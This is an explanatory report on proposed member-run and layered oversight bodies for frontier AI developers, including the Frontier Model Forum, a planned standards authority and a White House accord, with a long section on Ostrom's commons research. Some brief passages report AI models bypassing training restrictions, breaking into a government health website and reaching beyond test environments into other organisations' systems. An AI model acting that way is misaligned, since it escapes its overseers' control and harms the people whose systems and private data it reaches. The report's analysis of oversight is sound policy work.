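# Member-run and layered oversight bodies for frontier AI developers

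## What is a member-run oversight body, and why is one proposed for frontier AI?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable model, adaptable to many tasks, that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The word "could" is deliberate, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and a developer may have to choose its safeguards before it knows what the model can do.

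A member-run oversight body is an organisation whose members choose its leaders and write the rules they must obey. Farmers who share an irrigation canal have formed such bodies, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom based much of her research on cases like these. American brokerage firms also belong to one. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that three of the leading developers planned to set up their own body, modelled on the brokers'.

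Overseeing frontier AI companies involves three tasks: writing rules, checking that companies follow them, and penalising those that do not. Anderljung and colleagues similarly called for a process to set safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and some means of making developers comply. They considered industry self-regulation an important first step but did not expect it to be enough without government. The three tasks can be split between different bodies. A company can write its own rules, hire an outsider to check them and face no penalty, so it helps to ask who would do each task under any proposal.

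A member-run oversight body is a middle option between company self-regulation and state regulation. Its rules bind several companies at once and no single company can rewrite them, but every company has a say in what they are. Companies currently regulate themselves through frameworks of promises about how they will handle catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would create a state regulator for frontier AI. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, with "significant penalties" for failure, though the government has yet to settle which companies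 the rules would cover.

### Members, joining and the state

Arguments about "self-regulation" often run three questions together: who the members are, whether joining is voluntary, and whether a government stands behind the body.

The members may be firms, their employees, their users or ordinary citizens. *On Private Governance*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter essay whose author was about to take a consulting role with a nonprofit in this field, defines private governance as all the rule-setting, enforcement and settling of disputes that happens outside formal government. It says this does not have to mean governance by industry. Who the members are matters a great deal because a developer's worst failure would mostly harm people outside the company, whereas farmers who neglect their canal go short of water themselves.

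Whether membership is compulsory and whether the state backs the body are separate questions. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, argues for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. He wants a supervised SRO, in which a government agency must approve the rules and penalties and can override them. His examples, all bodies for firms, fall into three combinations of membership rules and state backing.

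| Members | May a firm stay out? | Does a government supervise the body? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Yes | No | Frontier Model Forum, a safety group of AI developers |
| Firms | It may choose among several bodies | Yes | New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, for companies that list their shares |
| Firms | No, if it wants to trade securities | Yes | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for brokerage firms |

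The table has no row for compulsory bodies without government involvement, because it generally takes a law to force a firm to join. The government may also oversee an industry directly without supervising its self-regulatory body. For example, no agency supervises the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees the industry itself.

"Member-run" is also a matter of degree. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry. A body can also change category over time. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers should at first submit models to a standards body voluntarily, and later have to pass its tests before release in the United States.

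### The race between rivals

Thomas names four problems that any regulator of frontier AI must deal with, and he puts competition first. A company that spends longer on safety releases its model later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay for the computing power needed for the next one. Every developer might prefer that all of them test thoroughly, but each has a reason to cut its own testing while the others cut theirs. This is a collective action problem, and a rule that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of caution. Rivals who agree on such a rule among themselves risk breaking competition law, so Thomas wants Congress to write the body into law, as it did for the brokers.

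His main illustration is Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace for everyone, and the paused company would no longer be at the frontier, where it could do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

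In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only competition but also an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of the strongest safeguards, some of which no company could build without government help. It also blamed its own methods of measuring risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A member-run body would have the same measurement problem, because common rules do not make a vague threshold clearer.

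The pledge had also been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, point to a footnote in the previous version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they stress that the company kept all its existing protections. Anthropic therefore gave up a conditional promise about the future, which is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund still accept that the collective action problem is real.

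Anthropic replaced the pledge with two conditional commitments. It promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all of them can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. An overseer that inspected every developer could supply that information, which is the best argument for a common body that the episode offers.

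A developer can evidently slow down on its own. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. OpenAI had held models back too, and Grande's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* reported that the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses while asking for tighter rules. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "costly delays", and a company can reverse a pause it chose to make.

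Some critics doubt that the companies are merely trapped. Anthropic says it builds frontier models partly to show rivals that responsible practice is possible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this draws those rivals into racing for capability as well as safety.

Even at its strongest, the race argument supports common rules but does little to establish who should write them. Anthropic itself says in its policy that it would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and Amodei argued in June 2026 for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. The case for letting members run the overseer must therefore rest on other grounds, chiefly what members know and how fast they can act.

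### Knowledge, speed and irreparable harm

To judge a model's risk, an overseer needs details of its training data, its training methods and its test results. Companies keep much of this information secret, and some of it exists only as the working knowledge of their staff. Government pay scales and hiring rules make it hard for agencies to recruit people who could interpret it. Thomas proposes that developers lend researchers and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules, and that the oversight body use members' fees to pay its own employees market wages. FINRA raises about $1.3 billion from its members' fees, almost as much as the SEC's budget.

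An incident in Australia shows how much outsiders can depend on AI developers for information. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into part of a government health website that held private files. OpenAI alerted the Australian government in September by emailing a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Proponents can fairly say that insiders hold the knowledge an overseer needs, but this case shows that insiders do not always share it promptly. A body of developers would learn no more than a ministry does unless it could compel its members to report.

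Rules for AI also go out of date quickly. A framework written for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4 three years later. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Legislatures rarely move that fast, but FINRA comes closer. Its minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A full rewrite goes through public comment and often takes a few months.

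*On Private Governance* gives another reason to keep the state out of this rapid revision. Governments can imprison people and seize their property, so citizens have good reason to want government rules that are stable and predictable. A private body without such powers can experiment more freely. This argument is sensible but limited, because a procedure that lets members tighten a rule in a week also lets them loosen it just as fast. Anthropic's February revision increased reporting but dropped the pledge to pause.

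The remaining problem Thomas identifies is harm that nobody can put right afterwards. The threat of being sued for damages is supposed to make companies careful about dangerous products, but it gives them no reason to guard against losses larger than they could pay. Insurance covers little of the excess. Private insurers offer nuclear plants only $500 million of cover, less than they offer for a single commercial aircraft, and the government has to insure the next tier of losses.

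Checks must therefore come before release. Thomas imagines a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results. If the results were poor, it would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the body failed to act, the supervising agency could go to court itself. A government regulator could run the same procedure if it had the staff to set the tests.

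### Who would write the rules?

The basic objection is that the companies writing the rules would gain from weak ones. The result is known as capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. The danger looks greater in AI than in finance because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence.

Thomas argues that every form of regulation is open to capture, including the present arrangement, in which technology companies lobby out of public view. A supervised body would at least move their influence into a formal procedure, with public comment, independent directors on the board and a government agency that makes the final decision. He is less worried that established developers would write rules to keep newcomers out, since frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train and compliance would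 add little to that. However, even rules that add little cost could suit one company's way of releasing models and rule out another's.

This answer depends almost entirely on the government agency. Without it, a group of competitors would be setting their own standards, which is roughly what the Frontier Model Forum already allows. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. California's government has taken a firmer position. In November 2026, it published recommendations that the state, not the companies, set the baseline standards (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state has also passed a law on licensed private verifiers,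 who would assess models from outside the industry.

Two terms describe arrangements with more than one overseer. Layered oversight means that smaller bodies sit inside larger ones, which supply powers that the smaller ones lack. In American finance, for example, a broker punished by FINRA can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Polycentric governance means that several formally independent centres make rules, each taking account of what the others do. These centres can be arranged in a hierarchy but don't have to be.

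At the end of 2026, the United States has several centres of AI governance, but they form a polycentric system only if they adjust to one another, for instance by accepting the same audit. The federal government favours voluntary safeguards. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's summary in *United States*. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which declares that no state, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

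## What have AI developers set up so far?

By early December 2026, frontier developers had one working association, the Frontier Model Forum, and plans for another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Six companies had also made a set of promises in an accord with the White House. Neither the Forum nor the accord has any known penalty of its own for a company that falls short, and the Authority's planners have not said publicly what penalties it could impose.

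### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry association that aims to advance the safe development and deployment of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six companies were its only members at the end of 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). None of the six was Chinese, although DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were by then closing in on the frontier. In July 2026 TechCentral described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum.

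The Forum consults its members and publishes technical reports, some of which explain how to put a frontier safety framework into practice. These frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were the core of the safety commitments that developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Forum also gives its members a channel for sharing information about risks. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied belonged to a larger group, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up. The researchers could not establish that companies shared information about risks there, but they were more willing to credit the Forum with such sharing.

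The Forum helps with the first of the three tasks of oversight, setting rules, by drafting guidance that its members may turn into their own rules. It has no known role in the other two, checking members and penalising them. A company can disregard the Forum's technical reports, or leave the Forum, without breaking any law. A company can also compete at the frontier without joining, as xAI has.

### Forum members and the promises of 2023

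A club without powers might still improve its members' conduct through advice and peer pressure. The best evidence comes from voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They agreed, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it.

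The commitments were often vague. In one, companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams and to protect children, but the wording didn't specify what would count as success. So Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. Two of the team independently judged all 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Its score was the share of the 30 points it earned.

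OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average across all 16 companies was 53.3%. The six Forum members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Amazon and Meta, the lowest-scoring members at 66.7%, still scored higher than IBM, the highest-scoring non-member at 53.3%.

That gap of almost 34 points may partly reflect other differences between the companies. The members all build powerful models, whereas some of the other companies largely do not develop models, so a promise to secure model weights hardly applied to them. The members had also all signed in the first round, in July 2023. Signatories in that round averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were those whose business practices already fitted the commitments, which could explain the difference.

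Inflection does not fit that explanation well, because it signed early, in July 2023, but scored just 36.7%. It did not belong to the Forum, but one company's score cannot separate the effect of membership from other differences between members and non-members. Comparing each company before and after it joined would be more informative. The study scored each company only once, so it cannot show whether Amazon or Meta, which had been members for only about seven months when the scoring period closed, changed after joining.

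Membership also earned points directly, through an indicator for belonging to a forum that shared information on risks. Seven companies received credit for this, largely because they were in the Forum. The indicator was worth 3.3 percentage points, so it can explain only about a tenth of the gap. The study also measured only what companies had published, so a company with excellent security that had published nothing about it would have scored zero. Since the Forum wrote its technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, membership could have improved a company's documentation more than its practices.

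For catastrophic risk, the low scores matter more than the ranking. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, a Forum member. Companies have some reason not to publish details of their security, because these could help an attacker. However, at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

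Wang and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to how the commitments were designed. The White House collected public promises but created no way to monitor them and set no automatic consequences for companies that did little. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success and suit the kind of company making them. They also want companies to disclose what they have done, for instance in a public report six months after signing. These recommendations offer a way to judge both of the newer arrangements.

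### The planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do more than the Forum. It grew out of Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for an industry-funded body with government backing. The proposal appeared about a month after the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to TechCentral, the shutdown showed that the US government could switch off the most powerful models overnight. Developers had an obvious interest in a more predictable procedure. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, although xAI's Elon Musk only called it a good starting point for discussions.

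On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal supervision, but according to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

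The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Certification could matter a great deal, because a developer that can hire any auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. But it only helps if companies must use certified auditors, and the Authority's enforcement powers remain unsettled. FINRA, the Authority's model, has compulsory membership and government backing. Without them, the Authority could impose only the penalties its members agreed to accept, and a member facing a severe one could resign.

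Much of this account is provisional, including the name. The Information relied on people familiar with the matter, and Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the report. The working group had discussed several well-known figures as possible chief executives.

As of early December, the Authority did not appear to have launched. In September its planners hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator claimed that it formally launched in early October, but no reliable report supports this.

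Its membership is also uncertain beyond the three companies planning it. Microsoft and xAI had welcomed Hassabis's proposal, but neither was named among the organisers. Nor were Amazon and Meta, the other two members of the Forum. Some smaller developers are hostile. The chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them. His complaint has some force, whatever the standards turn out to contain, because the body is being designed by three of the companies it would oversee.

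### The White House accord

The Trump administration did endorse a form of self-regulation that September, though a looser one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to "layers of controls and audits":

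1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities of its models, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff with the necessary authority check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
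3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the clause on hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the systems meant to contain them, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes.

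The signatories, who are competitors, also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices together. The accord creates no new legal duties, although it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

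The outside audit is the most important addition to the promises of 2023, but its scope is narrow. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are operating as intended, not whether they are good enough or whether a model is safe to release. A company with undemanding controls could pass if they worked as designed. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the document establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different examinations.

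The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards that freedom as a strength. It argues that companies avoid the usual costs of licensing when they can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and that the audit may still uncover faults before they cause damage. If something goes wrong, the audit records could help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. This is a reasonable case for auditing in general, but a less convincing one for letting each company choose its own auditor, since the records will be only as good as the questions the auditor asked.

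Cato also suggests that, because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that broke them. But the accord does not define "robust" controls or name anyone to judge them, so a broken promise would be hard to prove. It is also unclear whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, or whether the government would respond to a failure with a fine or something closer to a ban. Cato worries that this leaves officials free to punish a company with little justification, but the same vagueness would also let them do nothing.

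Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement, which gives two deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place. They also "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others.

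The technical controls have no published completion date. The companies agreed to announce only "a roadmap and timeline" for them by 31 December, according to a longer extract from the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against except each company's own intentions. The White House calls the standards "internal", so each company may be free to write its own.

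Measured against the advice of Wang and colleagues, the accord improves on 2023 because it requires an outside check and now has dates. It does less well on precision, and it makes the same demands of Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, as of OpenAI. Most importantly, none of the four commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, so the public could learn that an audit had taken place without learning the result.

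### How the arrangements compare

| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Operating since 2023 | Planned, with no confirmed launch | Signed in September 2026 |
| **Members** | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (at the end of 2024) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning it | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
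| **Rules** | Technical reports that companies may follow | Intended standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents | Four commitments, with minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| **Checks** | None known | Outside auditors, whom the Authority would certify | An internal team, an auditor of the company's choice and a board committee |
| **Penalties** | None known | Not settled | None in the accord, though the FTC might act on a broken promise |
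| **Government role** | No supervision | No supervision planned | The White House signed the accord and agreed deadlines with the companies, but has no new legal powers |

The Authority and the accord could complement each other. The accord requires auditors but does not supply a common test or a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. The Authority's planners want it to provide both. But nothing made public so far commits the accord's signatories to using the Authority's standards, and half of the signatories are not among the Authority's planners.

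Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are involved in all three arrangements. xAI, which had stayed out of the Forum, signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. No Chinese developer is a party to any of the three. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new company reached the frontier and declined to follow the accord. A court might eventually treat the four commitments as the industry's standard of care and hold the newcomer to them, but only if someone brought a case.

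## When do associations of citizens govern themselves well?

People who share land or water have run their own oversight bodies for centuries. Since at least 1435, farmers near Valencia, Spain, have made rules for their canals and fined those who broke them. Other groups with a similar problem have failed. In one Sri Lankan village, fishers kept adding nets until most of the profits were gone, although they could see what was happening.

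### The commons problem

A commons is a shared resource that is hard to fence off, and whatever one person takes from it leaves less for the others. Fisheries, pastures and underground water are typical examples. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described what he called the tragedy of the commons, using the example of a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the cost of the overgrazing, so each herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

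Many scholars concluded that only an outside power could prevent the tragedy. Some wanted the state to control the resource, and others wanted the state to divide it into private property. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, denied that either was the only solution. She began with a game in which two herders share a meadow and each chooses whether to hold back or overgraze. The table shows how one herder's earnings depend on what the other does.

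| | The other holds back | The other overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **No regulator** | | |
| Hold back | 10 | −1 |
| Overgraze | 11 | 0 |
| **Regulator that is always right** | | |
| Hold back | 10 | −1 |
| Overgraze | 9 | −2 |
| **Regulator that is right 70% of the time** | | |
| Hold back | 9.4 | −1.6 |
| Overgraze | 9.6 | −1.4 |

Without a regulator, each of two herders earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does. So both overgraze and earn nothing, when they could have earned 10 units each by holding back. A regulator that fines every overgrazer 2 units solves the problem, because each herder then earns more by holding back, whatever the other does.

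But suppose the regulator misses 30% of overgrazers and wrongly fines 30% of the herders who hold back. Overgrazing pays better again, and each herder ends up losing 1.4 units, which is worse than having no regulator. With a fine of 2, the regulator must be right more than 75% of the time to change anyone's behaviour. A larger fine lowers that threshold, to 55% for a fine of 10, but it also costs an innocent herder much more.

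Private ownership has its own difficulties. If rain falls on one half of the meadow this year and the other half next year, a herder who owns only one half will sometimes have no grass. Sharing the whole meadow spreads that risk. Fish and flowing water are even harder to divide because they move from one property to another.

Ostrom's alternative was for the herders to agree on a limit themselves and pay someone to enforce it. The agreement binds them only if both accept it, and it is worth having as long as each herder's share of the enforcement cost is below 10. The herders know the meadow better than a distant official does, and they see each other's animals every day. Ostrom argued that scholars had overlooked an option that real communities were already using. She did not claim that it would always work. Herders can misjudge the amount of grass, and their enforcement can break down.

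### Eight design principles

To find out why some of these communities lasted, Ostrom compared mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan with irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines. Their rules differed too much for any particular rule to explain their success, so she looked instead for features the arrangements shared. She identified eight, which she called design principles. The last applies only to larger systems.

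1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends, so members who hold back are not simply leaving more for outsiders.
2. Rules that fit local conditions. Limits on use suit the particular place and match what each member contributes, so people have less reason to find the rules unworkable or unfair.
3. A say in the rules. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them, so those who know the resource best can correct rules that work badly.
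4. Monitoring. The people who check the resource and its users are members themselves or answer to the members, who can dismiss a careless guard.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of a breach, which deters persistent offenders without driving away someone who slipped once.
6. Cheap ways to settle disputes. Members can quickly get a local ruling on what a rule means, so a disagreement is less likely to become an excuse for ignoring the rule.
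7. The right to organise. Outside governments accept the members' right to make rules, so a member who dislikes a rule cannot easily persuade officials to overturn it.
8. Nested layers. Small groups manage local matters inside larger groups that manage shared ones, so each group deals with problems of its own size.

Monitoring was the hardest part to explain. Someone who watches and punishes a neighbour bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit, so theorists had expected members to leave the job to others. Ostrom argued that most members promise to follow the rules as long as most others do. Monitoring is useful to the members who do it because they learn whether others are still following the rules.

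Good rules can also make monitoring take almost no extra effort. In Alanya, Turkey, local fishers draw lots for named fishing spots each September and then move along one spot every day. A fisher who sneaks into a good spot will meet the person assigned to it that day. The fishers developed this system over more than a decade of trial and error, and they deal with the few breaches at the local coffeehouse.

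Members may break a rule for understandable reasons, and a small penalty can take that into account. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles on land that was still closed. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the village headman had set the opening date too late. The village still penalised them, but let them donate to the school instead of giving the usual sake. A harsh fine might have led them to dispute the whole system rather than just the date.

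### How Valencia's farmers share water

The Turia River supplies about 16,000 hectares of farmland around Valencia through eight main canals. The region gets little rain, and more than 80% of the farms are smaller than one hectare. Farmers on seven of the canals have their own irrigation communities. The members are the people who own land entitled to the canal's water. Every two or three years they elect a chief officer, called the syndic, who must also farm land on the canal. They also elect a committee that decides when to close the canal for maintenance.

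Each plot of land carries a right to water in proportion to its area. In most seasons water is scarce, so farmers take turns. Each farmer may take as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none, and then the next one opens his gate. A farmer who is not ready misses his turn. During a severe drought, the crops in greatest need come first, and the syndic and his staff increasingly decide how long each farmer can draw water.

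Cheating is hard to hide under this system, and everyone who enforces the rules is watched too. The next farmer in line is usually working near the canal, waiting for the water, and can easily see what the farmer ahead of him is doing. He can also watch the ditch-riders, the paid guards who patrol the canals. The syndic supervises the ditch-riders and can lose his own job if he fails to share out the water fairly.

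The syndics of the seven canals settle disputes in a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, which meets on Thursday mornings outside Valencia's cathedral. The presiding officer questions the parties, who come without lawyers, and the syndics decide the case immediately. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision. Other farmers come to watch, so they also learn how the court interprets the rules.

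The best evidence on penalties comes from Castellón, a similarly organised irrigation district whose books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The rules allowed heavy fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the person could afford. The accuser kept a third of the money and the syndic received the rest. That gave both a reason to find offences, though such small sums limited the temptation to invent them.

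About two-thirds of the people fined in a given year appear in the book only once. Ostrom gives no set fine for a second or third offence at Castellón. Penalties escalated more clearly in the Japanese villages she studied. A guard there might settle an occasional breach for some cash and sake. Villages also confiscated offenders' tools and horses, and charged fines ranging from very low to extremely high for their return. In the worst cases, they shunned or even banished the offender.

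Small fines seem to have been enough to keep water theft rare at Castellón. By Ostrom's rough estimate, 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all. The books record about 200 illegal takings, a rate of 0.8%. The guards must have missed some, but even if they missed three out of every four, the rate would have been only about 3%. The number of fines was high because the guards watched closely, not because cheating was widespread.

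### A fishery that failed

The fishers of Mawelle, on the southern coast of Sri Lanka, had good rules too. They caught fish from the beach with nets half a mile long, and the beach had room for only two nets at a time. The catch also varied with the time of day and the side of the beach. The fishers therefore used the nets in a sequence that gave each one a turn at the best times and places. Paul Alexander, who studied the village around 1971, never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although the village had three murders during his stay.

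The rotation worked well with about 20 nets. But it guaranteed a turn to every net that joined, so a family could increase its share of the catch by building another. Each new net added little to the total catch and mostly took turns from the others. A 1933 national law was supposed to limit the number of nets to those already in use, and officials registered 32 but did not enforce the limit. A new road and an ice factory then opened up the market for fresh fish, prices quadrupled between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 the village had 71 nets.

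Many fishers wanted to stop the growth in the number of nets. They petitioned the government repeatedly and in 1946 won a limit of 77, but people with political connections could still get around it. In the 1960s two local faction leaders used their links with politicians to register 24 more nets. The other fishers tried to exclude the new nets by restarting the sequence before their turn came. In 1966 this led to a brawl at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By 1971 the village had about 100 nets, and the average net went into the water just seven times that year.

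Mawelle lacked five of Ostrom's principles. It had no effective limit on who could join, no forum in which the fishers could change the rules, and no adequate way to settle disputes. The government did not respect the fishers' right to organise, and no larger body of users supported the village. The fishers did have rules that suited the beach, and they monitored one another. Ostrom's table of cases also credits Mawelle with graduated sanctions, but her text does not.

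The boundary and the right to organise mattered most, because the fishers had found a way to keep the new nets out and the state stopped them from using it. The fishers would have done better if officials had either enforced the national limit or let the village enforce its own. Ostrom's argument therefore leaves a role for government, since self-government at Mawelle needed a government willing to support the members' rules.

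### Do the principles separate success from failure?

Ostrom checked her list of principles against other cases. The long-lasting arrangements had all the principles that applied to them, while no failed case had more than three. She found none clearly in place in the Turkish fisheries of Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, which suffered badly from overcrowding. Alanya's lottery fell between the two groups. It was working, but Ostrom judged it fragile because its fishers had no rule to limit newcomers and only weak arrangements for changing their rules.

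This comparison was suggestive, but she had drawn up the list from the successes and then judged the failures herself. She called it speculative and would not say that any of the principles was strictly necessary.

Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) carried out a much larger test in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They analysed 91 studies that had explicitly or implicitly evaluated the principles, and concluded that the evidence supported them well. They kept all eight principles but split the first, second and fourth into two parts each (*Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management*).

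The three principles they split had each combined two different requirements:

- **Boundaries.** A group needs to know who its members are, and also where the resource begins and ends.
- **Local fit.** Rules must suit the place, and what members take must also be in proportion to what they put in.
- **Monitoring.** Someone has to watch the users, and someone has to check the condition of the resource itself.

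The distinctions are useful because a community can meet one half of a principle and fail the other. For example, fishers might watch each other closely but not notice that the fish are disappearing.

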